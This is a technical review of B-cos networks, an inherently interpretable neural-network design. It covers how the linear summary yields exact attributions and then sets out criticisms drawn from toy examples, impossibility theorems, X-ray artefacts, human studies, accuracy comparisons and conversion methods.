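# Criticisms and limits of B-cos networks, Moritz Böhle's approach to faithful explanation

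## How a B-cos network explains its own decisions

A B-cos network is a neural network in which each output equals a sum of contributions from parts of the input, such as the pixels of a photograph. The name comes from its basic operation, which scales the output of an ordinary unit by a power of a cosine. In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) introduced the design for image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as "horse" or "car". They wanted to get the explanation of a decision from the same arithmetic that produced it, without a second method to estimate the explanation afterwards.

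The design grew out of Moritz Böhle's doctoral work. According to his 2024 CV, he earned degrees in physics and computational neuroscience in Berlin, then started his doctorate in March 2019 at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, under Bernt Schiele and Mario Fritz. He defended his thesis in May 2024 and moved to Kyutai, an open-science AI laboratory in Paris. His newer work there is more about efficiency than explanation. *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) studies ways to feed images into language models using fewer computing resources.

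A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, which training adjusts, and adds up the results. Most units also add a bias term, a learned constant that doesn't depend on the input. In a classifier, the last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the network's answer. An attribution divides a logit among the parts of the input and is usually shown as a heatmap over the image.

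### The trouble with explaining a network afterwards

Most attribution methods are post-hoc, meaning that they produce heatmaps for networks that were trained without explanation in mind. Böhle began with this approach. In 2019, he and his co-authors applied layer-wise relevance propagation to networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. This method passes a network's output backwards through the layers and divides it among the inputs. The heatmaps highlighted brain regions that the disease is known to affect, which looked encouraging. But a heatmap can agree with medical knowledge and still be wrong about the network, and Böhle acknowledges in his thesis, *Towards Designing Inherently Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2024), that nobody knew whether the networks had really used those regions.

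Later he worked with Sukrut Rao and Schiele on a test that avoids this difficulty. They restricted the flow of information so that certain parts of the input could not affect the output. Some popular post-hoc methods still assigned importance to those parts, so their explanations were provably wrong in those cases. The thesis also cites a 2018 test by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced a network's trained parameters with random ones and found that some methods still produced much the same heatmaps.

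Böhle defines an explanation as a simplified representation of a model that accurately describes some aspect of it, answers a specific question and is easy for people to understand. Faithfulness refers to the accuracy of that description. A faithful description may still not answer the question being asked. A network's gradient, for example, accurately describes how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, but it does not necessarily show which pixels mattered most for the decision, which is the question Böhle sets out to answer in his thesis.

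Böhle responded by changing the network itself. On the project's web page, he argues that people find ordinary networks hard to understand because training doesn't constrain how they solve a task, and that adding such constraints makes faithful explanation possible. His first attempt, the CoDA network of 2021, computed new weights for every input. It gave detailed explanations but did not scale easily to large image collections. B-cos networks apply the same principles in a much simpler design.

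### The B-cos transform

An ordinary unit without a bias term computes wᵀx, the sum of each input times its weight. The same quantity can be written as ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w), where ‖w‖ and ‖x‖ are the lengths of the two vectors and the cosine measures how closely they point in the same direction: 1 if they are aligned, 0 if they are at right angles. So an ordinary unit can produce a large output because the input resembles the weights, or simply because the weights are large. The B-cos transform removes the second possibility and makes the first more demanding:

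B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

Here ŵ is w rescaled to length one, and B is an exponent the designer picks, usually 2. With B = 1 the extra factor disappears, leaving an ordinary linear unit with weights of unit length. Böhle and colleagues, whose aim was interpretability, note that earlier researchers had tried an equivalent of the B = 2 case in the hope of better performance.

Take a unit with two inputs, x = (3, 4), weights ŵ = (1, 0) and B = 2. The length of x is 5. The ordinary product ŵᵀx is 3, the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6, and the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. To get the contributions, fold the cosine into the weights, which gives effective weights of (0.6, 0), and multiply each by its own input. The contributions are (1.8, 0), and they add up to the output. (The second input gets nothing, although it did affect the cosine.)

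A higher exponent reduces the output more when the weights and input point in different directions. The same unit outputs 3 with B = 1 and 1.08 with B = 3. A unit whose weights point in the same direction as the input, ŵ = (0.6, 0.8), outputs 5 for every value of B, and its two inputs contribute 1.8 and 3.2.

### From many layers to one matrix

A layer is a set of such units working on the same input. Write a for the vector that enters the layer. Each unit has its own weights ŵ and its own factor |cos(a, ŵ)|^(B−1), and for a given input that factor is just a number. Multiply each unit's weights by its number, stack the results as the rows of a matrix W̃(a), and the layer's output is

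W̃(a) a

This is an ordinary matrix product, except that the matrix changes when the input changes. Böhle calls such functions dynamic linear. The output of the first layer is the input to the second, and so on, so a network with L layers computes

y = W̃_L(a_L) ··· W̃_2(a_2) W̃_1(x) x

Multiplying the matrices together leaves a single one, the linear summary:

y = W(x) x

The example extends to two layers. A second unit in the first layer has weights (0.8, −0.6), which are at right angles to x = (3, 4), so its output is 0 and the layer's output is (1.8, 0). A unit in the next layer has weights (0.6, 0.8). Its cosine with (1.8, 0) is 0.6, so its effective weights are (0.36, 0.48) and its output is 0.36 × 1.8 = 0.648. Multiplying the two layers' effective weights first gives the same output. The first layer's effective weights are (0.6, 0) and (0, 0), so the combined weights are (0.216, 0),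 and 0.216 × 3 = 0.648.

For a real classifier, W(x) has one row per class. Multiplying the "horse" row by the image, entry by entry, gives each pixel's contribution to the horse logit. These contributions add up exactly to the logit, a property called completeness. Stopping the same calculation at an intermediate layer gives each pixel's contribution to a unit in that layer.

The linear explanation also covers components that don't look linear. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended the design to attention layers, which mix information from different parts of the input in proportions that depend on that input. For a given input the proportions are fixed, so the mixing is a matrix product. Normalisation layers, which rescale signals to keep training stable, divide by a measure of spread, and for a given input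 this is multiplication by a fixed number.

This kind of exactness is fairly easy to achieve. Many conventional networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Without bias terms, such a network also satisfies y = W(x)x exactly, but its W(x) generally makes little sense to a human viewer. Any advantage B-cos networks have here must therefore come from what training does to the matrix.

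### Alignment pressure

Because ŵ has length one, the output of a B-cos unit cannot exceed ‖x‖, and it reaches that limit only when the weights and input are aligned. The output of a network built from such units is also bounded, and it reaches its maximum only if every unit does. Training can increase an ordinary network's logits by enlarging its weights, but in a plain B-cos network it has to turn the weights towards the input, an effect Böhle calls alignment pressure.

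Training pushes the weights to align with the input only if the objective rewards large outputs. Böhle and colleagues therefore used binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The loss falls as the correct class's logit rises and the others fall. Over many images, the weights should align with patterns typical of a class, since only those raise the right logit without raising the wrong ones.

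A toy problem in the 2022 paper shows the effect of B by using a single unit to separate a red cluster of points from another class. With B = 1, the best weights depend heavily on where the other class lies, as they would for any linear classifier. As B grows, the best weights come to point toward the red cluster wherever the other points are, so they become a kind of prototype of "red".

In the 2023 paper, Böhle and colleagues looked for the same effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They varied B from 1 to 2.5 and scored the explanations with the grid pointing game, which joins images of different classes into a grid and measures how much of the positive contribution to a class comes from the image of that class. As B increased, the scores clearly improved and the pictures drawn from W(x) looked more like the objects, but accuracy fell somewhat.

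The argument from the bound is less secure for the larger networks that followed. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, which Böhle co-wrote, point out that these networks put normalisation layers back in. A normalisation layer after a B-cos layer cancels any overall scaling, so the length of the weights doesn't affect the output. They dropped the unit-length rule and still got good results throughout. This suggests that the results depend mostly on the exponent, and that the argument about a maximum output applies mainly to networks without normalisation layers. Without the unit-length rule, a conventional network is also close to a B-cos network with B = 1 and bias terms added, which makes it possible to convert trained models.

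In the usual image encoding, a black pixel is three zeros, so it could never contribute, whatever its weights. Böhle's networks instead receive six values per pixel, [r, g, b, 1−r, 1−g, 1−b], which always add up to 3, so even a black pixel can contribute. This encoding also gives each colour its own direction, so a viewer can see the aligned weights as a colour picture.

### The case against bias terms

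With bias terms, the collapse into one matrix leaves a remainder:

y = W(x) x + b(x)

The remainder b(x) is everything the bias terms add to the output throughout the network, and it isn't attributed to any pixel. Suppose a network gives "cat" a logit of 7 and "dog" a logit of 5, and bias terms supply 3 of the first and 1 of the second. The pixels then contribute 4 to each class, so the contribution maps for "cat" and "dog" have the same total even though the network predicts "cat".

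Böhle and colleagues trained B-cos networks on CIFAR-10 with bias terms left in and with several kinds of normalisation layer, then measured how much of the gap between the top two classes came from the bias terms. With batch normalisation and instance normalisation, bias terms made up most of the gap in some models. With layer normalisation they did not seem decisive, and with position normalisation they appeared to favour the runner-up. Because bias terms can strongly influence a decision, the researchers set them all to zero in their convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, so that the input's contributions account for the whole logit. In normalisation layers this meant removing the learned constant and, for batch normalisation, the stored average that the layer would otherwise subtract.

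Completeness in the strict sense holds only for the convolutional versions of B-cos networks. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and add a learned vector to each patch to mark its position. Part of the output comes from these vectors, so the contributions of the image alone do not add up to the logit. Böhle and his colleagues acknowledge this, report that they saw no harm to interpretability in their experiments, and leave a design without such vectors to future work.

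Some networks without bias terms still learned a substitute for them. In one ResNet-18, the edge of the image made large positive contributions to every class. Every image has an edge, so it can serve as a constant. Features of the object then made negative contributions to the wrong classes. The explanation showed these contributions correctly, but it was not much help in understanding why the network had recognised the object. Changing the training target for wrong classes from zero to 1/C, where C is the number of classes, fixed the problem. A fixed offset in the training objective makes a logit of exactly zero correspond to this target, so pushing the logits of wrong classes far below zero no longer reduced the loss.

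### Exact and readable

The edge example shows the difference between two claims that phrases like "inherently interpretable" combine. The first is that the linear summary is exact, which follows from algebra and which anyone can check for a given network by adding up the contributions. The second is that people can read the summary and learn why the network answered as it did, which no derivation can establish. Both are aims of the 2022 paper, but its evidence for the second consists of example images and scores on automatic tests.

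In the 2023 paper, a B-cos version of DenseNet-121, a common type of convolutional network, scored 92.1% on the grid pointing game with ImageNet photographs. Integrated gradients, a popular post-hoc method, scored 41 percentage points lower when applied to the same network. This is good evidence that the contributions fall in the right place. But the grids used only images that the network already classified correctly and with high confidence, and a score for location cannot show what a viewer would conclude from the heatmap.

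Böhle emphasized accuracy when he made the case for the design in a 2022 interview with CVPR Daily, a magazine published during a leading computer vision conference. He said that the field had been used to a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and that with the right design "we can maintain accuracy but build inherently interpretable models". According to the article, though, the original accuracy is kept "for the most part". He also hoped to extend the approach to language and audio.

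In his thesis, Böhle is more open about what was still missing two years later. He writes that the work covers only image classifiers and has yet to be extended to text, audio and other visual tasks. He expects the cost of training large models from scratch, which can run to millions of dollars, to hold back any new type of network, including his own. He also argues that the linear summaries are easy for people to understand because they resemble the relevant parts of the image and locate them well, but he grants that this "might seem intuitive" and that he had not tested it in studies with human participants.

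## Does an exact sum of contributions give understanding?

An exact sum does not settle what each input did, because there are many ways to divide an output among the inputs. The one-unit example from the previous section shows this.

### Three exact answers for one unit

The unit, with weights (1, 0) and B = 2, turned the inputs x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4 into an output of 1.8, all of it credited to x₁. Setting x₂ to zero makes the input point in the same direction as the weights, which raises the cosine from 0.6 to 1 and the output from 1.8 to 3. So x₂ was lowering the output by 1.2, although its contribution was 0.

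This follows from the definition of the B-cos transform. For positive x₁, the unit computes

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² / √(x₁² + x₂²)

and x₂ appears only in the denominator. The linear summary treats the cosine as a fixed number, so an input that acts only through the cosine gets neither credit nor blame.

Other methods divide the same 1.8 differently. Input times gradient multiplies each input by the rate at which the output changes with it. At (3, 4) those rates are 0.984 and −0.288, which gives 2.952 for x₁ and −1.152 for x₂. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average the change in output from adding an input, over every order in which the inputs could be added. If absent inputs count as zero, adding x₁ raises the output by 3 when it comes first and by 1.8 when it follows x₂, so x₁ gets 2.4. Adding x₂ changes nothing when it comes first and lowers the output by 1.2 when it follows x₁, so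 x₂ gets −0.6.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear summary | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Input times gradient | 2.952 | −1.152 | 1.8 |
| Shapley values | 2.4 | −0.6 | 1.8 |

All three are complete, so completeness gives no reason to prefer one. The same problem arises for whole networks. Doubling the input of a plain B-cos network doubles its output, and for any smooth function that scales this way, the input-times-gradient contributions sum to the output.

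The methods give different values for x₂ because they measure different things. The linear summary shows how much each input contributed to the output with the cosines held fixed. The gradient shows the effect of a small change, and Shapley values measure the effect of removing inputs. The linear summary therefore doesn't show how the decision would change if part of the image were different.

What counts as a weight is also partly a convention. For example, a function that multiplies its two inputs, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4, outputs 12. It is dynamic linear with weights (x₂, 0), which credit all 12 to x₁, but also with weights (0, x₁), which credit all 12 to x₂. The B-cos design resolves this ambiguity by always counting the cosine as part of the weights. This rule is sensible, but a different rule would divide the output differently among the inputs, and the contributions would still add up exactly.

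### Evidence that the dynamic weights work better

A defender of B-cos networks could reply that a toy unit proves little, and that explanations should be judged by how well they do on trained networks. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *B-cos LM*. They turned BERT and other language models into B-cos networks, then used two measures to compare the dynamic weights with input times gradient on HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled toxic or not toxic.

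Comprehensiveness measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls when the tokens (words or pieces of words) that an explanation ranks highest are removed, and a bigger fall is better. The sequence pointing game, a text version of the grid pointing game, joins two texts with different labels and measures what share of the positive contribution to each label comes from the text with that label. An explanation that ignores the labels scores 50.

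The dynamic weights scored 59.66 on comprehensiveness, against 44.93 for input times gradient. On the sequence pointing game, they scored 77.57 against 53.57, so input times gradient was barely better than an explanation that ignores the labels. These large differences are a good practical reason to use the dynamic weights.

They don't resolve the disagreement about x₂, though. Comprehensiveness depends only on how an explanation ranks the tokens, and the sequence pointing game counts only positive contributions. In the toy example all three methods rank x₁ first and give it all the positive credit, so both measures would score them equally. The explanations being compared may also not both be complete. BERT contains normalisation layers, so doubling the input no longer doubles the output, and the contributions from input times gradient need not add up to the logit.

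Another experiment by Wang and colleagues separates exactness from faithfulness more clearly. They trained B-cos BERT with different values of the exponent B. The sum is exact for every B, yet comprehensiveness was 55.09 at B = 1, 59.64 at B = 1.5 and 27.11 at B = 2.5. They attribute the fall to sparse explanations at high B, where most tokens get scores near zero, which makes their ranking unreliable.

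B-cos explanations usually beat post-hoc methods, but not always. On news articles, the B-cos version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, scored 86.63 on the sequence pointing game. The conventional version scored 90.38 when explained with DecompX, a post-hoc method that tracks each token's contribution through the layers.

### What the linear summary takes as given

In transformers, the attention weights, the proportions in which a layer mixes information from different tokens, play the same role as the cosine. The linear summary treats them as constants. But the layer works them out by comparing the tokens with one another, and the contributions leave that step out. A token whose only effect is to direct attention towards other tokens gets a contribution of zero, like x₂. (Some circuit research in mechanistic interpretability freezes attention in the same way.)

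Böhle and colleagues got their best results with vision transformers when they computed the attention weights with ordinary linear transforms instead of B-cos ones. The explanation treats these weights as fixed, so it leaves out a computation that the B-cos transform also does not directly constrain.

In vision transformers, positional embeddings (learned position vectors) keep an image's contributions from adding up to the logit. They cause a different problem in text. Wang and colleagues attribute the output to the sum of the word, position and token-type embeddings, where the token-type embedding marks which text a token belongs to. This accounts for the embeddings, but each published token score mixes the word's contribution with that of its position. The two could be separated exactly, because the linear summary applies the same matrix to both.

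### Do the impossibility theorems apply?

Two mathematical results might seem to rule out the kind of explanation B-cos networks are designed to give. The first, from *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019), concerns piecewise-linear networks, which compute wᵀx + b with a fixed w and b inside each region of the input space. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that, in general, no heatmap for these networks can have both of two properties. One is completeness, which for them means that one can recover the output from the heatmap and the input. The other is that the heatmap stays the same throughout a region, since the network applies the same formula there. Both cannot hold in general because the formula has one more number, b, than the heatmap has entries.

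Srinivas and Fleuret exempt bias-free networks from their theorem, and this covers B-cos networks without bias terms. They also show that the output of a bias-free ReLU network equals input times gradient. In such a network W(x) is the gradient, so the same numbers give both the shares of the output and the sensitivity to small changes. When B is above 1, W(x) and the gradient differ, as in the toy unit, which has effective weights of (0.6, 0) and a gradient of (0.984, −0.288). The unit's weights also change continuously with the input, so it has no linear regions and the theorem doesn't apply. But a similar conflict remains, because the weights that account for the output don't describe its sensitivity.

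Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved something more worrying. Suppose a person uses an attribution to decide whether raising some feature would raise or lower the model's output. For any method that meets their conditions, the person can't be sure of doing better than random guessing:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the worst-case rate of correct answers when the behaviour in question is present, and specificity is the worst-case rate when it is absent. The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the input but receive the same attribution.

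The theorem has three main premises:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the output minus the average output on some baseline, such as a black image.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- **Richness:** the class of models includes ones that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere.

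Whether W(x)x meets them depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the six-value colour encoding and the baseline is all zeros, a plain B-cos network outputs zero at that baseline, so the contributions are complete in the required sense. But the network's output must double when its input doubles, which excludes most of the models that the proof needs.

If the input is instead the ordinary colour values, the class of models may well be rich enough, because the encoding pairs each value r with 1 − r, which gives the network a constant. But the baseline is then a real image, whose logit is usually not zero, and the contributions add up to the whole logit rather than to its difference from the baseline's logit. Linearity is doubtful in both cases, because W(x) depends on how a network computes a function as well as on which function it computes. So the theorem, as stated, does not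 cover the B-cos explanation.

Bilodeau and colleagues warn against two inferences that both fail for a single B-cos unit. A zero attribution doesn't mean that the output is insensitive to the feature; x₂ is an example. Nor does a positive attribution mean that raising the feature raises the output. For a unit with weights (0.28, 0.96), B = 2 and inputs (1, 1), the first input contributes about +0.25, but raising it to 2 lowers the output from 1.09 to 1.03.

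Their remedy is to state the question precisely and then query the model many times with the feature changed. On image data, all five attribution methods they tested did about as well as random guessing at such questions. They did not test the B-cos summary, so its score is unknown. The remedy works for B-cos networks as well as for any other.

### Exact maps that are hard to read

Even someone who only wants an exact sum of contributions has to be able to interpret it. Böhle and colleagues changed the training target for a ResNet-18 that used image edges as a substitute for bias terms, but they also found a way to interpret the original network. They subtracted the average explanation over all classes from the explanation for one class, which cancelled out the edges and left a map focused on the object. Both maps are exact. The first divides up the class's logit, and the second divides up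 the difference between that logit and the average over all classes. Viewers often want to know about this difference because the network picks the class with the highest logit.

Something similar may happen in text. BERT adds special markers at the start and end of every input, so they are always present, like the edges of an image. Wang and colleagues found that on HateXplain, where about 60% of the labels are positive, a network with B = 2.5 attributed more to these markers and predicted "toxic" far too often. They found no such label bias on datasets with balanced labels.

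In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Anti-Aliased B-cos Networks*, Kleinmann, Agnihotri and Keuper (2025) report a more serious problem: grid patterns all over the explanation maps for chest X-rays. Böhle and his co-authors had already noticed such patterns in ResNets and attributed them to the way these networks shrink their internal images. A strided convolution moves its filter several pixels at a time, and if it samples too coarsely, fine detail turns into false patterns, which is called aliasing. Kleinmann's team instead moved the filter one pixel at a time and then shrank the result with a layer that first removes fine detail. They tried two such layers: BlurPool, which blurs the image, and FLCPooling, which cuts out high frequencies.

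They measured what percentage of the positive contribution fell inside boxes marking the disease. The table gives their results for ResNet-50. For comparison, it also includes results for LayerCAM, a post-hoc method, on a conventional network. "Adjusted" training used altered copies of the images and repeated the rarer cases.

| Training | Explanation | Pneumonia | 14 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
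| Plain | LayerCAM, conventional network | 23.78 | 22.00 |
| Plain | B-cos | 11.16 | 28.02 |
| Plain | B-cos with FLCPooling | 28.25 | 28.98 |
| Adjusted | LayerCAM, conventional network | 26.16 | 22.44 |
| Adjusted | B-cos | 15.35 | 30.62 |
| Adjusted | B-cos with BlurPool | 25.75 | 29.65 |

Kleinmann and colleagues report that the boxes cover 11.65% of the image area, so the unmodified B-cos network's 11.16% on pneumonia is about what a map with evenly spread contributions would score. FLCPooling improved this to 28.25%. On the dataset with 14 conditions, however, it added less than one point, and BlurPool with adjusted training lowered the score slightly. The researchers suggest that the tighter cropping of those images made the task easier for the unmodified network.

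The contributions were exact, so the grid was part of what the network computed, not an error in the explanation. The remedy changes the network. No clinicians took part in the evaluation, so it is still unknown whether the cleaner maps would help a radiologist.

In language, it is hard to divide a score between words that work together. Wang and colleagues report that a phrase like "not good" usually gets a total score that fits its meaning, but that the score for "good" can be positive in one sentence and negative in another with the same overall sentiment. They note that other methods have similar trouble. These sign changes would be expected if "not" acts partly by changing how the network treats "good", as one factor in a product changes the effect of the other. The total for the phrase is probably safer to interpret than the score for either word.

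### What the human studies tested

People have judged B-cos networks in two studies. In the earlier one, *B-Cos Aligned Transformers Learn Human-Interpretable Features* (2023), Tran, Lahiani and colleagues built B-cos versions of vision transformers for classifying tissue and blood cells. They picked 32 images of colorectal cancer tissue and 56 of white blood cells at random, and produced maps for each image from the B-cos and conventional networks. They then removed the labels, shuffled the maps and gave them to two experts in histology and cytology. The experts ranked the B-cos networks higher for how well they focused on features known to matter for diagnosis. Tran and colleagues report that the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05).

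The blinding and the inclusion of every map, rather than a selection, are strengths. But the maps showed attention in the last layer and the results of a post-hoc method called transformer attribution, not the contributions from W(x)x. The study is therefore evidence that B-cos training changes what a network focuses on, but it provides little evidence about the exact sum. The ranking also favored maps that agreed with medical knowledge, which was the weakness of Böhle's early Alzheimer's heatmaps. A third expert suggested that the conventional network might be overfitting to patterns in the dataset that helped its performance. If so, a map that accurately showed those patterns would still look worse to a pathologist.

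Wang and colleagues did test the contributions themselves, with five annotators who were master's and doctoral students in computer science or computational linguistics. They chose 50 short texts from HateXplain and 50 from AG News, a collection of news articles, for which the B-cos and conventional networks predicted the same label. For every text, each annotator saw the prediction and four explanations in random order, one from the B-cos network and three from post-hoc methods applied to conventional BERT. The annotators scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on how easily they could understand the model's reasoning and on how closely it matched human reasoning. The B-cos explanations scored significantly higher on both, after a correction for multiple comparisons.

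The instructions may have favored B-cos explanations, which tend to be sparse, by reserving the top score for understandability for explanations "highlighting only the most relevant words". An annotator cannot tell from a tidy heatmap whether the network ignored the other words. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their definitions that an explanation can be easy to interpret without reflecting how the model reasons.

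They present their study as the first of B-cos networks with human participants. Tran and colleagues' pathology study involved experts two years earlier but did not show them the B-cos contributions, so the claim is true only of studies that show participants those contributions.

Neither study tested whether people could predict what a network would do. The pathologists ranked maps, and the students saw the prediction before they rated anything. A test of understanding would show people the contributions, change the input and ask them for the new output. Wang and colleagues give one example that could be used in such a test. A B-cos network with B = 1.5 wrongly labelled a post about racism as toxic, with 92.54% confidence, and its explanation attributed most of the prediction to the word "blacks". When they replaced that word with "whites", the confidence fell to 8.93%. Someone reading the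 heatmap could have predicted this drop, but someone reading the toy unit's contributions would wrongly expect no change from removing x₂.

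## Accuracy, computing cost and scale in image and language models

B-cos contributions explain only B-cos networks, so anyone who wants them has to use a B-cos network instead of a conventional model. The switch is easy to justify if the B-cos network is about as accurate and needs little more computation to train and run. B-cos image models are often nearly as accurate as conventional ones, but there is less evidence for language models, and it comes from small ones.

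### Accuracy on images

In their 2023 paper, Böhle and colleagues trained B-cos versions of many standard designs on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The loss in accuracy compared with the conventional versions depended heavily on the design. The B-cos ResNet-50 reached 75.9% accuracy, 0.2 points below the conventional network, and no convolutional network with the same standard training lost more than 2.0 points. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional design, lost 5.0 points. Among vision transformers, the smallest (ViT-Tiny) lost 10.3 points and the largest (ViT-Large) lost 0.7.

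The researchers note that the ConvNeXt training recipe was carefully tuned for the conventional version, and they expect similar tuning to help the B-cos version. They also found that the gap largely disappears when the conventional networks also have no bias terms. The B-cos ResNet-50 was 2.4 points ahead of that baseline.

This second comparison helps locate the cause of the loss, but it doesn't help someone choose a model, because they can use the conventional network with its bias terms. It also leaves out ConvNeXt and the transformers, where the largest losses occurred. Some of the bias-free baselines also look poorly trained. The reported differences imply that the bias-free ResNet-101 scored 70.1%, well below the smaller ResNet-50 at 73.5%, although the larger network does better when both have bias terms.

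### Converting trained networks

Training from scratch wastes the effort that has already gone into existing models. B-cosification, the conversion method from Arya and colleagues, starts by rewriting a trained network so that it computes exactly what it did before. The main obstacle is the input, because B-cos networks take six colour values per pixel and conventional ones take three. Conventional networks usually subtract the average from each colour value and rescale the result. If that gives s for red, the same procedure gives −s for the extra "1 − red" value. Replacing the old weight w with the pair w/2 and −w/2 then leaves the result unchanged:

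(w/2)s + (−w/2)(−s) = ws

(One side effect is that a pixel of exactly average colour becomes six zeros and can't contribute. The six-value encoding was meant to solve this problem for black pixels, and here it returns for a different colour.)

Arya and colleagues then change the network by setting B to 2, removing the bias terms and training further to recover the lost accuracy. Explanations from a converted ResNet-18 scored 87.6% on the grid pointing game, but only 33.9% with B left at 1 and 47.2% with the bias terms left in.

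The table compares ImageNet accuracy, in percent, for some of the networks that Arya and colleagues converted. The networks in the two ResNet-50 rows started from different trained weights, and the stronger weights came from longer training with more varied images.

| Network | Conventional | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original weights | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, stronger weights | 80.9 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
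| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.3 |
| ViT-Tiny | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| ViT-Large | 75.8 | 75.1 | 75.5 |

Conversion nearly closed the large gap for ViT-Tiny, and five of the twelve converted networks beat the conventional originals. Some of that gain probably comes from the extra training alone, which the originals did not get. The ResNet-18 with B left at 1 also improved, from 69.6% to 70.6%, while the full conversion reached 71.5%.

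The strongest starting network lost the most, 3.6 points. Its "from scratch" figure is also a weak comparison, because it comes from training with only 90 passes through the data. Böhle and colleagues had already trained a B-cos ResNet-50 to 79.5% with 600 passes, more than the converted network reached.

Arya and colleagues report that converted networks were on average 5.2 times faster to reach the accuracy of B-cos networks trained from scratch, but the two largest transformers with convolutional first layers never reached it. The speedup excludes the original network's training, which is reasonable when someone else has already done it.

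They also converted CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The first explanations were spread over the whole image, so they sharpened them by giving more weight to the image regions that best matched the text. CLIP itself weights the regions differently, so the sharper explanations are for a different score from the one CLIP produces.

### Copying a frozen model

Conversion worked less well on modern vision transformers, and Maser, Gairola and colleagues, in *Align Once to Explain*, developed a method called ALOE to address this. They keep the original model frozen as a teacher and convert a copy of it. Both receive the same unlabelled images, and training reduces

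1 − cos(E_copy(x), E_teacher(x))

where E(x) is the list of numbers, or features, with which a model represents image x. They apply the same penalty to the features of individual patches at one third, two thirds and the full depth of the network. Matching the final features alone gave an average accuracy of 75.51% over ten datasets, and the extra penalties raised this to 85.42%.

To measure what the copy had kept from the original, they trained a simple linear classifier on its features. For SigLIP2, Google's image-and-text model, the copy scored 83.67% on ImageNet, compared with 84.24% for the original and 75.84% for ordinary B-cosification. The paper's introduction links the ALOE result to about 3 million training images, but the setup section gives about 15 million for the models in the main comparison. The difference matters little, since a shorter run with only 150,000 images still reached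 83.33%. All these copies depend on a teacher trained on about 10 billion images.

ImageNet accuracy understates the loss on some other tasks. The score for recognising aircraft models fell from 75.48% to 70.05%. Maser and colleagues also copied DINOv3, Meta's image model. Estimates of distance in a photograph had about 21% more error when they used the copy's features instead of the original's. On one test of matching points between two views of a scene, the share of correct matches at the strictest setting fell from 35.90% to 26.53%.

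The contributions also explain only the copy. Two networks can compute nearly the same features in different ways, so a contribution map from the copy is weak evidence about how the original SigLIP2 computed its output.

### How much the grid pointing game can show

Much of the evidence for B-cos explanations of images comes from the grid pointing game, which Böhle's own group introduced with the earlier CoDA networks. The game uses only confidently classified images and arranges them in artificial grids. Real photographs are harder because the objects overlap and the background may help to identify them.

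The game also assumes that evidence for a class comes only from the image of that class. If a network uses a patch of a neighbouring image, an accurate explanation loses points for showing it. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge this.

Transformers compare all parts of the input with one another, so a grid of unrelated images affects them more than it affects a convolutional network. Böhle and colleagues therefore moved a window the size of one image across a two-by-two grid. In four of the nine positions, the window contains exactly one image, so the network can't mix information between images. The scores aren't comparable with those of convolutional networks, which were tested on three-by-three grids, because evenly spread contributions would score 25% on a two-by-two grid and 11% on a three-by-three grid.

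ALOE's results suggest that much of the improvement comes from the network rather than the linear summary. The post-hoc method AttnLRP scored 54.43% on the original SigLIP2, while the copy's built-in explanation scored 81.04%. But when Maser and colleagues applied other post-hoc methods to a copy of DINOv3, some gained around 30 points and came close to the built-in explanation.

They also ran a deletion test, which works like comprehensiveness but removes blocks of an image instead of tokens. The B-cos contributions did better than AttnLRP and integrated gradients. For SigLIP2, though, the best method was LIME, a post-hoc method that changes the image many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. This is roughly what one would expect from the toy unit, since LIME measures the effect of changes. The comparison isn't clean, because LIME explained the original model and the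 contributions explained the copy.

Evidence from outside Böhle's group is less favourable in at least one case. On the pneumonia X-rays, the unmodified B-cos network did worse than a post-hoc method. In a third human study, by Maser and colleagues, 41 online participants preferred ALOE's maps to every alternative, but the study did not test whether they could predict the model's behaviour.

### Training, running and explaining

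Training takes the most computation, and conversion reduces the amount needed. Large B-cos networks can also be harder to train from scratch. Böhle and colleagues found that their biggest transformers became unstable early in training, so they raised the learning rate gradually over 50,000 steps instead of 10,000.

Each layer of a B-cos network has to compute the length of its input and rescale every output, which adds a small amount of arithmetic. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs needs 589,824 multiplications for the ordinary product. With B = 2, the length and the rescaling add about 2,300 operations, or 0.4%. The actual slowdown could be larger, because graphics processors often spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic. Neither Böhle and colleagues nor Maser and colleagues report measuring the slowdown.

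Explaining a decision is cheap. Software can obtain the contributions to one output by passing backwards through the network once with the cosines held fixed. Wang and colleagues timed this for BERT on film reviews and compared it with post-hoc methods on the conventional model:

| Method | Seconds per text | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos contributions | 0.08 | 2.82 |
| DecompX | 0.76 | 48.38 |
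| LIME | 6.82 | 21.96 |
| Shapley value sampling | 37.22 | 21.95 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 67.46 | 29.09 |

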